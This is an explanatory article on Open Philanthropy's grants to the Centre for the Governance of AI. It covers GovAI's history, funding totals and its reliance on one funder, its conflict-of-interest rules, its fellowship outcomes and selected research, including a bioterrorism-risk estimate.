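# Open Philanthropy's funding of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)

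## GovAI's beginnings at Oxford and its move to independence

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a think tank that studies how governments and companies should manage advanced artificial intelligence and trains people to work on the subject. It has offices in Washington, DC and London. It grew out of a research group at Yale University, spent its early years at the University of Oxford, and left Oxford in 2021. GovAI has said that its largest funder is Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

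Most of the money Open Philanthropy gives away comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its staff look into possible recipients and recommend grants, which Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, usually pays. The same grant therefore tends to appear in two public databases. For example, Good Ventures' entry for a May 2020 grant, *Centre for the Governance of AI*, repeats Open Philanthropy's explanation of the award almost word for word. That grant was for "general support", which means the recipient may spend it on any of its work.

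### From Yale to Oxford

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, founded the group at Yale in 2016 as the Global Politics of AI Research Group. He had studied war before turning to AI, and according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*, his research at Yale dealt with peace between great powers and with reputation and honour as motives for fighting. Ben Garfinkel, who now runs GovAI, was a founding member. A Governance of AI Program followed in 2017 at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), where the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others had been writing about the dangers of very advanced AI for some years.

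The founding of GovAI in 2018 was mostly a change of name. GovAI's *Annual Report 2018* described the new name, "Center for the Governance of AI", as a signal of the group's past and planned growth. The core team then had five full-time researchers, along with a network of affiliates who often came to stay. In *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Dafoe put the group at almost a dozen people, presumably including some affiliates. Because of this history, accounts of GovAI's age differ. GovAI now dates its beginning to Yale in 2016, while other accounts start in 2018.

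Dafoe laid out the centre's programme in August of that year. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, separated the new field from AI safety. Safety research asks how engineers can build AI systems that do no harm, and governance research asks which institutions, incentives and rules should surround the people who build and use them. He sorted the questions into three clusters and compared the whole to planning a city:

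- The technical landscape covers what AI will be able to do, how soon, and how much time and money it will take to make it safe. A city planner would ask about the price and strength of steel.
- AI politics covers the rivalries and bargains between firms, governments and publics, including what might set off an international race and when a state might take control of AI research. In the city these are the developers, residents and businesses who want different things.
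- Ideal governance covers the institutions that everyone would choose to build if they could cooperate, which corresponds to the city's master plan.

The agenda concentrates on extreme risks. Dafoe listed four: totalitarian rule that AI makes very hard to overthrow, war between great powers, superhuman systems whose aims differ from human values, and a slow loss of those values as everyone adapts to competition. He argued that extreme risks often need earlier attention and that markets often neglect them, but he did not claim that any of the four was likely. He said he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already prioritized extreme stakes, including many in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Open Philanthropy was part of that audience. Dafoe took his strongest statement of what AI might do, a change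 on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, from a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy, which he quoted. He himself preferred a looser test that included any AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power.

### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Some of Open Philanthropy's early funding went directly to Dafoe's research. In 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended two gifts to Yale, totaling $299,320, for work on the global politics of advanced AI. They covered two full-time research assistants, travel, conferences, and salary, relocation and health insurance costs for Dafoe's coming year at FHI. After he left Yale, Open Philanthropy recommended a further £323,646 (about $430,000) to Oxford for the same research, bringing the total to roughly $729,000.

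The grants to FHI were far larger and are much harder to follow. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended £1,620,452, then worth $1,995,425, in general support that March. FHI planned to put £1 million of it into reserves, which stood at about £327,000 against yearly spending of around £1 million, and to hire junior staff with the rest. Nick Beckstead, who investigated the grant, based his case mostly on Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* he considered FHI's most significant output. AI policy was barely part of the case. The listed reservations included that FHI had "relatively limited experience with policy analysis and advocacy" and that its junior researchers worked without much supervision.

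A larger award followed in July 2018, worth up to £13,428,434 over three years according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute*. Open Philanthropy had committed $12,250,810 of this as of the last update, and the rest depended on whether FHI managed to hire. The award funded work on AI risk, biosecurity and "macrostrategy", FHI's word for the study of how present choices affect humanity's long-term prospects. The largest portions were for a training programme under the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, and for keeping and recruiting staff in biosecurity and in the Governance of AI Program. Other sources give slightly different totals because Open Philanthropy kept revising the award until January 2021. Good Ventures lists the September 2019 figure, which is £100,000 lower, and GovAI's report for 2018 rounds the total to £13.3 million.

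No specific amount of this FHI money can be attributed to GovAI. Open Philanthropy has confirmed that the 2017 grant helped fund part of the Governance of AI Program, and it named the programme as a main beneficiary in 2018, but it did not publish the programme's share in either case. GovAI received some of the £13.4 million, but far from all of it, since biosecurity and Cotton-Barratt's programme also had large claims on it. The uncertainty is large compared with the known sums. Five grants to FHI on Open Philanthropy's own list total about $19.9 million. Some of that went to doctoral places and a scheme for early-career researchers, which GovAI hoped would bring it recruits.

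GovAI had other early backers besides Open Philanthropy. It also thanked the Leverhulme Trust, a British research funder, and the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund gave $250,000 for a collaboration with the political scientist Baobao Zhang. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, gave Dafoe another $276,000, according to its *Governance of AI Programme* (2023). That grant was for work on Chinese AI research and policy thinking, relations between governments and AI firms, ways to verify international agreements, and the features of AI systems that might shape how states respond to them.

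### The first grant in GovAI's own name

Open Philanthropy's earliest listed grant under GovAI's name was for $450,000, in May 2020. It went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a Californian charity that supports university research groups, when GovAI was still part of Oxford and not a separate legal entity. Although the grant was formally general support, Open Philanthropy noted that GovAI planned to spend it on visits by two senior researchers and a postdoctoral researcher.

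In 2017, one Open Philanthropy investigator set out the strengths and weaknesses of FHI under his own name. In 2020, Open Philanthropy instead arrived at $450,000 for GovAI by combining the separate judgments of members of the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, which had reviewed GovAI's proposal. It published neither those judgments nor the rule for combining them, and said only that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in earlier write-ups. The same committee handled a grant of $939,263 for doctoral positions at FHI, and the text reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute* has the same stock sentence about pros and cons.

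A panel prevents any single enthusiast from setting the amount, but an outsider cannot tell whether its members admired GovAI's research, trusted Dafoe, or simply thought the visits were worth about that much. Including this grant, about $1.18 million can be tied with confidence to Dafoe and GovAI before the break with Oxford.

### Leaving the university

GovAI left Oxford after DeepMind, the AI company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, offered Dafoe a senior role. Oxford told GovAI that he could not hold posts at both the university and DeepMind, and that without such a dual appointment the centre could not remain an Oxford research centre if he took the job. GovAI's leaders chose to set up an independent nonprofit. *Centre for the Governance of AI*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, dates the change to June 2021.

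Oxford's decision determined when GovAI left, but its leaders had already been considering a move. They expected much less administrative work outside the university and more freedom to take on new activities. They also said that most of their collaborators now worked outside Oxford, at other universities, companies and think tanks. The relaunched organisation kept its research and its twice-yearly fellowship, and announced a conference, prizes for student research and a possible expansion of its policy advice. It was also considering making grants.

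The separation made little difference day to day. Garfinkel became acting director while still a research fellow at FHI, and the new GovAI worked from the same building as FHI. The move mattered more once FHI closed in April 2024, because a GovAI that had stayed would have needed a new home within three years.

### The objection over DeepMind

GovAI at first announced that Dafoe would stay on as a co-leader. A reader of the announcement objected that this was a severe conflict of interest. GovAI's research agenda included when and how governments should step in to control AI companies. Answers that favoured strict control could hurt Alphabet's share price, and Dafoe, who would help decide what GovAI studied, was about to draw an Alphabet salary. The worry extended to what GovAI might avoid studying. The reader had also claimed that Alphabet was legally bound to maximise its share price, but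 later withdrew that claim while standing by the rest. The objection does not depend on it, because an employer's interests can influence a researcher without any legal duty.

GovAI first replied partly by pointing to its record. It said its policy work had been cautious and had seldom argued for more or less regulation or praised particular companies. That is weak reassurance, because one would also expect a group with a conflict of interest to be reluctant to judge companies. The written rules that followed were more substantial. They gave Garfinkel, as director, the final say within the organisation. GovAI asked staff and affiliates to stay out of any decision in which they had a moderate or strong conflict, and to offer no opinions on it if the conflict was strong. It ruled out donations it believed might compromise its independence, and said it did not "currently" accept money from for-profit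 organisations.

These rules work fairly well for a single decision, such as whether to publish a ranking of AI companies by how responsibly they behave. They do less about the critic's concern, a slower influence over which questions a research group thinks worth asking, because there is often no particular decision to step aside from. The critic had also asked for a policy that would exclude corporate money, but the word "currently" left open the possibility of accepting it in future.

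Dafoe's position did change over time. By the relaunch he was president, an advisory role, and Garfinkel was in charge. Dafoe later chaired the advisory board, which GovAI planned to turn into its governing board once it was fully independent. That could have made the problem worse, but as of November 2026, GovAI's *Team* page lists four directors, none of whom works for DeepMind: Jeffrey Ding, Tasha McCauley, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Helen Toner. Dafoe, still a senior executive at DeepMind, is now one of GovAI's affiliates, as are several of his DeepMind colleagues.

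### From sponsored project to legal entity

GovAI became independent of Oxford in 2021 but had no legal entity of its own for three more years. During that time it operated under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and manages money for a project that isn't a legal entity. Its sponsor was the Centre for Effective Altruism, which later renamed itself the Effective Ventures Foundation. GovAI ran its own affairs, but the sponsor's trustees had legal authority over it, and its advisory board's recommendations were not binding. Beckstead, who had investigated both of the big FHI grants for Open Philanthropy, was one of those trustees until August 2023.

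The arrangement was always meant to be temporary, and it ended because of the sponsor's own plans. Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024) records that in November 2023 the trustees decided to turn every sponsored project into a separate organisation, after which they expected to wind the charity down. A year earlier, one of the charity's major donors, the foundation attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had gone bankrupt. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened an inquiry into Effective Ventures after the collapse and concluded in May 2024 that the trustees had met their legal duties.

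GovAI's *Annual Report 2023 + Q1 2024* announced a plan to set up entities in the United States and the United Kingdom. GovAI expected the work to take up a good deal of staff time, and hoped independence would make it easier to build a presence around the world. It completed its exit on 15 November 2024, according to Effective Ventures' *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025).

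GovAI's *Privacy Policy* (2026) identifies the new American entity, Centre for the Governance of AI, Inc., as the parent of the new British one. The parent is a 501(c)(3) organisation, the usual form for a tax-exempt charity in the United States, and the subsidiary is a company limited by guarantee, a common form for British nonprofits.

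## The grants since independence and GovAI's reliance on them

Between May 2020 and June 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended about $16.8 million in grants to GovAI by name. Nearly two thirds of this came in the nine months from October 2024, around the time GovAI left its fiscal sponsor. The total excludes earlier funding for Dafoe's research and for FHI.

| Date | Amount | Stated period | Purpose |
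|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $450,000 | None | General support (visiting researchers) |
| December 2021 | $2,537,600 | Two years | Field-building |
| September 2022 | $50,532 | None | Workshop on compute strategy |
| 2022 | $19,200 | None | Research assistant |
| May 2023 | $3,000,000 | None | General support |
| October 2024 | $2,500,000 | None | General support |
| November 2024 | $600,000 | Three years | General support |
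| November 2024 | $400,000 | Two years | General support |
| February 2025 | $2,995,207 | None | General support (two grants) |
| February 2025 | $441,613 | None | Field-building |
| May 2025 | $1,000,000 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| June 2025 | $2,800,000 | None | General support |
| **Total** | **$16,794,152** | | |

The total covers grants through June 2025. The amounts up to February 2025 come from Open Philanthropy's list, and the June 2025 amount comes from Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* (2025). The May 2025 figure of $1 million is the least well supported, because Good Ventures mentions in its June entry that Open Philanthropy had supported GovAI in May but gives no amount. Without it, the total would be $15,794,152.

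Published amounts can also change long after an award. Open Philanthropy listed the May 2023 grant at $1.5 million after an update in March 2024, while Good Ventures lists it at $3 million after another update that July. At least half of the money filed under 2023 was therefore added in 2024. Neither funder explained the increase, but it may have been part of a large new commitment from Open Philanthropy. GovAI wrote in spring 2024 that it was about to secure this commitment, which would cover most of its costs for two years with room to grow. The $2.5 million grant in October may also have been part of it.

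### How the grants compare with GovAI's spending

GovAI spent $3.9 million in 2023, including $2.5 million on staff and contractors. Its spending rose to $6.07 million in 2024 (GovAI, *Annual Report 2024*, 2025) and $11.9 million in 2025 (GovAI, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026). Staff costs were about 60% of the budget in both 2024 and 2025. The share for facilities and equipment, mainly rent, rose from 10% to about 20%, partly because GovAI was fitting out a new London office.

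Open Philanthropy's 2025 awards to GovAI total $7,236,820, equal to about 61% of what GovAI spent that year. Awards are money promised during the year, which GovAI can spread over several years or partly hold back. It can also pay this year's bills with last year's grants, so the percentage doesn't show how much of GovAI's 2025 spending Open Philanthropy funded. The December 2021 award, for example, was meant to last two years. If GovAI spent it evenly, about $1.27 million went on costs in 2023, almost a third of that year's spending. Comparing 2023 awards with 2023 spending would leave that money out.

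The size of the grants relative to GovAI's spending also depends heavily on how awards are dated. Grants dated 2024 equal 58% of GovAI's spending that year, or 82% if one also counts the $1.5 million added to the 2023 grant between March and July 2024. Moving that $1.5 million from 2023 to 2024 lowers the 2023 figure from 77% to 38%.

From 2023 to 2025, Open Philanthropy awarded GovAI about $13.7 million, equal to about 63% of the roughly $21.9 million GovAI spent. This share is an estimate, since some of the 2025 money was probably for 2026 and later. It is consistent with GovAI's statement, made while it still had a fiscal sponsor, that most of its funding so far had come from Open Philanthropy. GovAI names its main donors each year but does not publish how much each one gave, so outsiders cannot work out the exact share.

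### Why Open Philanthropy funded GovAI

The fullest public explanation is Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, a general account written when Joe Biden was president-elect. It begins with a story from 1991, when the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on the nuclear weapons of the collapsing Soviet Union. The task force's report strongly impressed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a programme that had helped dismantle more than 7,600 warheads by 2013. Open Philanthropy hoped to fund something comparable for AI. It accepted that it might never manage this, but thought the stakes justified trying.

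The stakes it had in mind were those of "transformative AI", software that changes the course of the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The difficulty was knowing which policies to support. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might prevent a catastrophe, for example, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Open Philanthropy called this "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether reaching a goal would do good or harm, and used some made-up numbers to show why it matters:

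- A $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing. Its expected value is 40 units.
- Another $1 million grant has the same 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value is only 20 units, even though it is twice as likely to help as to hurt.

This reasoning favours research over advocacy, at least until the funder has a better idea of what to advocate. Open Philanthropy gave GovAI as its example of research that could show which goals were worth pursuing, and named it again under field-building. Its examples of training and advice for governments were two other grantees, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the Wilson Center. So the original case for GovAI was mainly that it would work out what good policy looked like and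 bring people into the field, and less that it would influence governments directly.

In the same account, Open Philanthropy guessed that less than 35% of each of its large general grants to FHI, discussed earlier, had supported AI governance. For the 2018 award, that would be less than $4.3 million of the $12.3 million it eventually committed. It stressed that these were only guesses and played no official role in its budgeting.

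Open Philanthropy has explained its later grants to GovAI in much less detail. For the $2.5 million grant of October 2024, it wrote only that GovAI conducts research and helps build the research community, and it used the same sentence for the $400,000 it gave a month later. The June 2025 entry's sentence about GovAI's plans for research and a "talent pipeline" had already appeared word for word in Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — AI Field Building*, the entry for the 2021 grant.

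One of the smallest grants has the most specific explanation. According to the explanation reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Centre for the Governance of AI — Compute Strategy Workshop*, the grant was for a meeting of experts on chip design, the infrastructure behind large AI models, and governance. They were to discuss compute governance, the use of computing hardware to pursue AI policy goals, as a way to reduce existential risk.

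None of the multimillion-dollar entries includes a reason for the amount, a result Open Philanthropy hoped to see, or reservations like those Beckstead listed for FHI in 2017. Open Philanthropy may well have studied GovAI's work closely in private, but its published material does not show why it kept increasing its support or what would have made it stop.

GovAI's work still appears to match what the funder wants. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance, with a deadline in January 2026, offered money for research, training programmes and general support for organisations.

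### Other donors

GovAI has always had funders besides Open Philanthropy. In its first years after leaving Oxford, it had substantial support from the Waking Up Foundation, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2023 it also received large donations from the Fickel Family Foundation and an anonymous donor, and more than $100,000 from small donors. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is listed among its large supporters for 2024 and 2025. Frank Batten IV and several anonymous donors also gave in 2024.

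Grant amounts are available mainly for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It gave GovAI $116,000 in 2023, according to Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)*. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists an award of $756,000, but $696,000 of it is a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only as other people donate. The fund introduced such pledges partly to make the organisations it supports less dependent on a few donors. Even the full award would equal only about 6% of GovAI's spending in 2025.

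The award came from a process with twelve evaluators in three groups. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who is also a director of GovAI, was one of the six evaluators in the main group, which recommended no money for GovAI. Most of the money came from a group concerned with fairness and from a calculated average of all the evaluators' views.

Some of these donors share Open Philanthropy's outlook. The Long-Term Future Fund belongs to the effective altruism movement, and Tallinn has long given money to reduce existential risk. More donors like these would protect GovAI if one left, but might do little to widen the range of opinions among its funders.

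### Does the reliance threaten GovAI's independence?

Journalists have criticised Open Philanthropy's influence on AI policy in general. A narrower worry is that GovAI, which gets most of its money from Open Philanthropy, may avoid conclusions its funder would dislike. Open Philanthropy would not have to ask for this. GovAI's staff know who pays for most of their salaries, and they could drift towards questions that interest the funder without anyone deciding that they should. This resembles the earlier objection to Dafoe's job at DeepMind, except that the interest here is a philanthropist's rather than a company's commercial one.

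A philanthropist can still have views and commitments. In 2017, Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI, one of the companies whose conduct GovAI studies. It also had a theory of which risks from AI mattered most, and GovAI would be a natural place to argue that the theory was wrong. GovAI might publish a report concluding that Open Philanthropy had spent its AI governance money badly, but it would be taking a risk that a group with ten equal donors would not.

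Leaving GovAI would not necessarily free a researcher from this pressure. By the time of its general account, Open Philanthropy had also funded work at CSET, the RAND Corporation, the Center for a New American Security, Stanford University and 80,000 Hours, among others. A researcher who fell out with Open Philanthropy might find that it also funded their next employer. I think this matters more than Open Philanthropy's share of GovAI's budget, because even if GovAI had many donors, it would still hire from and send people to a field with one dominant funder.

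At least $12.7 million of the $16.8 million, about three quarters, was general support, so GovAI could choose its own projects. This protects GovAI's independence while a grant lasts, but does less when the grant runs out, because Open Philanthropy can decide not to renew it. Only three of the entries in the table have a stated period of more than a year, and GovAI needed several new awards in 2024 and 2025 to pay for its growth.

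The donation rules that GovAI adopted after the DeepMind objection are less useful for limiting its reliance on its largest donor. The ban on corporate money is clear, though outsiders cannot check whether anonymous donations comply with it. GovAI also promised to refuse compromising gifts, but it decides which gifts are compromising. It would find it very hard to reach that conclusion about its largest donor, because refusing that money would mean losing most of its budget, whereas refusing a doubtful gift of $50,000 would be much easier.

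GovAI has acknowledged this reliance. In its report for 2023, published in 2024, it committed to finding a wider range of supporters and expected to hire a full-time fundraiser that year. A year later it repeated the commitment and planned the hire for 2025. In its report for 2025, GovAI named more than ten new operations staff but no fundraiser, and did not repeat the commitment. It may still have broadened its support, since it received money through two online donation platforms and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview. But the estimates above show no clear fall in Open Philanthropy's share.

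A sudden withdrawal by Coefficient Giving would hurt GovAI more now than in 2023, because GovAI now has 40 full-time staff and a central London office to pay for. Its 2025 spending exceeded that year's Open Philanthropy awards by about $4.7 million, more than it spent in all of 2023. If other donors covered most of that gap, GovAI could probably survive as a much smaller organisation. It would be in a worse position if the money came largely from earlier Open Philanthropy grants.

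### Board members with ties to Open Philanthropy

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, sat on GovAI's advisory board in its first years outside Oxford. She already worked at Open Philanthropy when it wrote its general account of AI governance grants, which credits a colleague of the same name with its wording for transformative AI. Open Philanthropy made the May 2023 grant while she was on the board. It has not said publicly whether she took part in that decision, and GovAI's recusal rules would not have covered decisions made at Open Philanthropy.

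Cotra's seat let the funder see and discuss GovAI's plans, but gave it limited power because the board's advice was not binding. Cotra and Dafoe both left in 2024, when GovAI turned the advisory board into a formal board of directors. A funder's employee would have had much more authority on the new board.

Helen Toner, who served on the advisory board and is still a director, worked at Open Philanthropy as a research analyst before joining CSET, where she was interim executive director in early 2026. CSET is also a grantee of Open Philanthropy, so she kept some connection to the funder after changing jobs. Her connection is weaker than Cotra's was, because Toner does not work for the organisation that decides on GovAI's grants.

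## The researchers and training programmes that the grants supported

Most of Open Philanthropy's money for GovAI was general support, so outsiders cannot trace a particular paper or career to a particular grant. GovAI might also find this hard, since several donors pay into the same budget.

Only the 2020 award and the two small grants of 2022, about 3% of the total, had a narrower purpose. Open Philanthropy described the field-building award of December 2021 as covering both research and training, which is nearly everything GovAI does. The grants are therefore best judged by what GovAI as a whole did with its budget.

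### Fellowships and scholar posts

GovAI's largest training programme is the three-month Seasonal Fellowship. Each fellow has a supervisor from GovAI's staff or its wider network. According to GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*, fellows spend two weeks exploring AI policy before choosing a research project, and then meet their supervisor every week. They might produce a journal article, a report or an opinion piece. Fellows also attend seminars and question experts. The programme began with a cohort of four and very little structure. Emma Bluemke, GovAI's research manager until early 2024, did much of the work to turn it into an organised course.

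The Research Scholar post is a one-year visiting position for people who are usually further along in their careers than fellows. Scholars also have more freedom than fellows, and can do policy or technical research, advise officials, take a secondment, or start a new organisation. The programme has stayed small, with 14 scholars in 2024 and 15 in 2025, while the fellowship has grown quickly.

| Year | Seasonal Fellows | Applications |
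|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | Not published |
| 2023 | 24 | 670 |
| 2024 | 36 | 9,700 |
| 2025 | 81 | 18,000 |

GovAI's annual report gives the number of fellows in 2025 as 81 in its account of the programme but 74 in the director's opening note, without explaining the difference. The higher figure fits GovAI's statement that the programme grew by 125% in a year. Both figures are well above its target of 60.

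Applications rose much faster than places. GovAI had about one place for every 28 applications in 2023 and one for every 220 in 2025, although some people who apply in one year are competing for places in the next. Much of the increase probably reflects the surge of public interest in AI. GovAI also noticed more mid- and late-career applicants who wanted to move from neighbouring fields.

The first Washington cohort started in October 2025. Until then, every fellow had gone to Oxford or, from 2025, London. GovAI designed the Washington programme for people who want careers in US AI policy, and the programme stresses work with both political parties. GovAI planned to host around 100 fellows across the two countries in 2026. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents 36 people who took part between January and April, as many as in all of 2024. By November 2026, GovAI was describing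 two Washington cohorts a year of about 20 fellows each, and was taking applications for summer 2027 in London and Washington.

GovAI has also begun training people for jobs other than research. In summer 2026 it planned to try out an "Applied Track" for fellows with experience in areas such as communications, operations and fundraising. They work on projects that GovAI or partner organisations propose, and the partners have included the UK AI Security Institute, Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving, GovAI's largest funder, has therefore been able to use fellows it helps pay for on its own projects. This may be good training, but it also puts newcomers in early contact with the field's dominant funder.

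### What happens to the fellows afterwards

About 60% of alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship, according to GovAI. Most of the others are in graduate education, temporary posts or different fields, a category that includes technical AI safety. GovAI published the figure in early 2026, before anyone from the 2025 cohorts had been out for a full year, so it covers the smaller, earlier cohorts. The much larger recent ones could do better or worse.

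Many of the fellows counted in the 60% figure might have found similar jobs anyway, so it doesn't measure how many people the fellowship brought into the field. GovAI picks its fellows from a very large pool, presumably favouring those who already have strong records and a serious interest in the subject. Suppose that 45% of equally strong applicants who narrowly missed a place were working in AI governance a year later. The fellowship would then have raised the rate by 15 percentage points. If the rate among those applicants was also 60%, the fellowship would have had no visible effect on whether people entered the field, though it might still have made them better at their jobs.

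GovAI could test this by following the applicants it almost accepted, or by drawing lots among the finalists it found hardest to separate. It would probably have to combine several years of results, because with 80 people in each group, a gap of 10 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

Even a good comparison could overstate the benefit to the field. If a fellow gets a job at a government institute that another capable person would have taken, the field gains only the difference between the two candidates. This matters less when employers cannot fill their vacancies, which GovAI says has usually been the case in AI governance.

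There are reasons to think the fellowship helps. Garfinkel, reviewing 2021, wrote that many people had made large sacrifices to enter the field, such as retraining, moving across the world or leaving better-paid careers. Three paid months with a supervisor make such a change less risky. In GovAI's first comprehensive alumni survey, in 2024, the average respondent estimated that the programme had advanced their career by a year and increased their future impact by 50%. But former fellows cannot know what careers they would have had without it, and those who benefited may have been more likely to reply.

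The best outside data come from Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers 647 people from nine programmes who mentioned their fellowships on LinkedIn. Of the 118 from GovAI, 24 had done at least one other fellowship, including 12 who did one afterwards. Clay thought it was inefficient for so many people to take a further fellowship, but a reader replied that some people need six months to change career instead of three. Calvin Duff, one of GovAI's 2026 Winter Fellows, had spent a decade in the British Foreign Office. He studied how Chinese internet users discuss Western essays on transformative AI. He then became a senior fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, according to its *2026 AI Policy Fellows*.

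Clay also estimated that around 80% of alumni across the nine programmes still worked in AI safety, but he judged this quickly and without a formal definition. He could not yet work out how many of them would have entered the field without a fellowship. A grantmaker who read the analysis said they found such programmes puzzling to evaluate.

### Lennart Heim and other careers

Lennart Heim's career is the strongest example in the programmes' favour. He joined GovAI as a Winter Fellow with limited experience, then became a Research Scholar and later a staff researcher. Within about two years, GovAI considered him a leading figure in AI governance. He specialised in compute governance, and between January 2023 and March 2024 he wrote or co-wrote at least six papers on chips, data centres and cloud providers. In early 2024 he left to lead work on technical governance at RAND, an American research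 organisation. He still works there, teaches at its graduate school and remains an adjunct fellow at GovAI.

Heim was given more time and responsibility after he did well at each step, which is how the programmes are supposed to work. Open Philanthropy's two-year award of December 2021 covered much of this period and probably paid part of the cost. Open Philanthropy also funded RAND, so Heim moved from one of its grantees to another. He might have succeeded by a different route. GovAI called him "in many ways an advertisement" for its training, so he is probably one of its best results rather than a typical one.

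Several of the people who run GovAI's research have been there much longer. Garfinkel, the executive director, studied physics, mathematics and philosophy at Yale and earned a doctorate in international relations at Oxford. Markus Anderljung was a consultant at EY in Sweden before joining GovAI, where he became head of policy and later director of policy and research. GovAI now lists him as principal researcher. Jonas Freund, who published his earlier work as Jonas Schuett, specialises in how AI companies manage risk. Robert Trager leads the work on international governance.

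Others have left for AI companies or government. Jade Leung, who helped found and lead GovAI, went to OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Anne le Roux, who helped set GovAI up outside Oxford, joined Anthropic in 2023 as chief of staff to its president, and Bluemke joined a year later. Former fellows have taken jobs at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

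GovAI counts the moves to companies as successes, but their value depends on what people do there. Someone who strengthens a company's safety policy may achieve more than they could at a think tank, but someone who mainly helps the company grow may add to the risks that Open Philanthropy was paying GovAI to study. Clay guessed that about 30 of the 647 people in his data worked at leading AI companies outside teams explicitly devoted to safety, but he did not say how many came from GovAI.

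### The research teams

GovAI's research staff grew from 11 to 17 in 2025. In late November 2026 it listed 15 scholars on one-year posts and about a dozen longer-term researchers, so scholars made up more than half of the research staff. At least four of them had been Winter Fellows earlier that year. John Halstead, the director of research, was once a Research Scholar. Training and research overlap so much that even GovAI would find it hard to say how much of a general grant went on each.

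In 2025 GovAI set up two formal teams. The Risk Management Team, under Freund, studies AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out what the companies will do if their models become dangerous. The Threat Modelling Team works out how AI could contribute to particular disasters. Luca Righetti started it, and Halstead took over as Righetti moved to more practical biosecurity work. For 2026 the team planned to publish studies of threats including cybercrime, chemical weapons and attacks on electrical grids.

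Other researchers work on regulation, AI agents and economics. In 2023 GovAI hired Sam Manning as its first staff specialist in the effects of automation on work, a subject quite different from the four extreme risks in Dafoe's original agenda. Manning contributed to an estimate that language models could directly affect 17% of the tasks done at the average American company, or 47% if companies partly build the models into their other software. He also worked on a randomised trial in which AI tools raised productivity by 34% to 140% on most of the legal tasks tested.

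### Righetti's estimate of bioterrorism risk

AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but a test score does not show how much more likely an attack has become. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) tried to estimate this increase for one scenario, in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. State programmes and weapons that do not spread from person to person, such as anthrax, would need separate estimates.

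His model has six parameters:

- how many people have a given level of scientific training
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
- what share would be caught or stopped
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

Righetti chose values using past cases, comparisons with other rare events, interviews and a forecasting survey. He then imagined an AI system that passes two tests. In a randomised trial, it enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus, and an expert panel rates the attack plans it helps produce as satisfactory. Righetti estimates that, without further safeguards, the system would raise the annual chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. These are averages over many years, most of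 which would have no attack.

Righetti's estimate of the probability with AI help is very uncertain. His 90% range runs from 0.15% to 13%, and the lower end equals his central estimate without AI help. Six specialists and five superforecasters (people with excellent records of prediction) reviewed the report and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% without AI help and 0.6% with it. These are close to Righetti's figures, but the reviewers had read his first, which may have moved their estimates towards his.

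The difference affects the report's main practical conclusion. Righetti valued the extra 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion, the threshold for "severe harm" in OpenAI's safety framework. The reviewers' medians imply only 6,000 extra deaths, or about $50 billion at the same value per death. A company using the model would therefore have to decide whose numbers to trust before it knew whether the threshold had been reached.

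So far the clearest use of the estimate is within GovAI. It planned to write up the method for other researchers and extend its work on biological risks to help people set thresholds. Righetti also put the model online so that readers can change the assumptions. GovAI's annual report, published soon afterwards, does not name a company or government that had based a decision on the estimate.

### The 2023 survey of safety practices

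In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) surveyed experts on which precautions AI companies should take. They invited 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023, so the Open Philanthropy grant of that May can have paid for little of it, though earlier grants may well have contributed.

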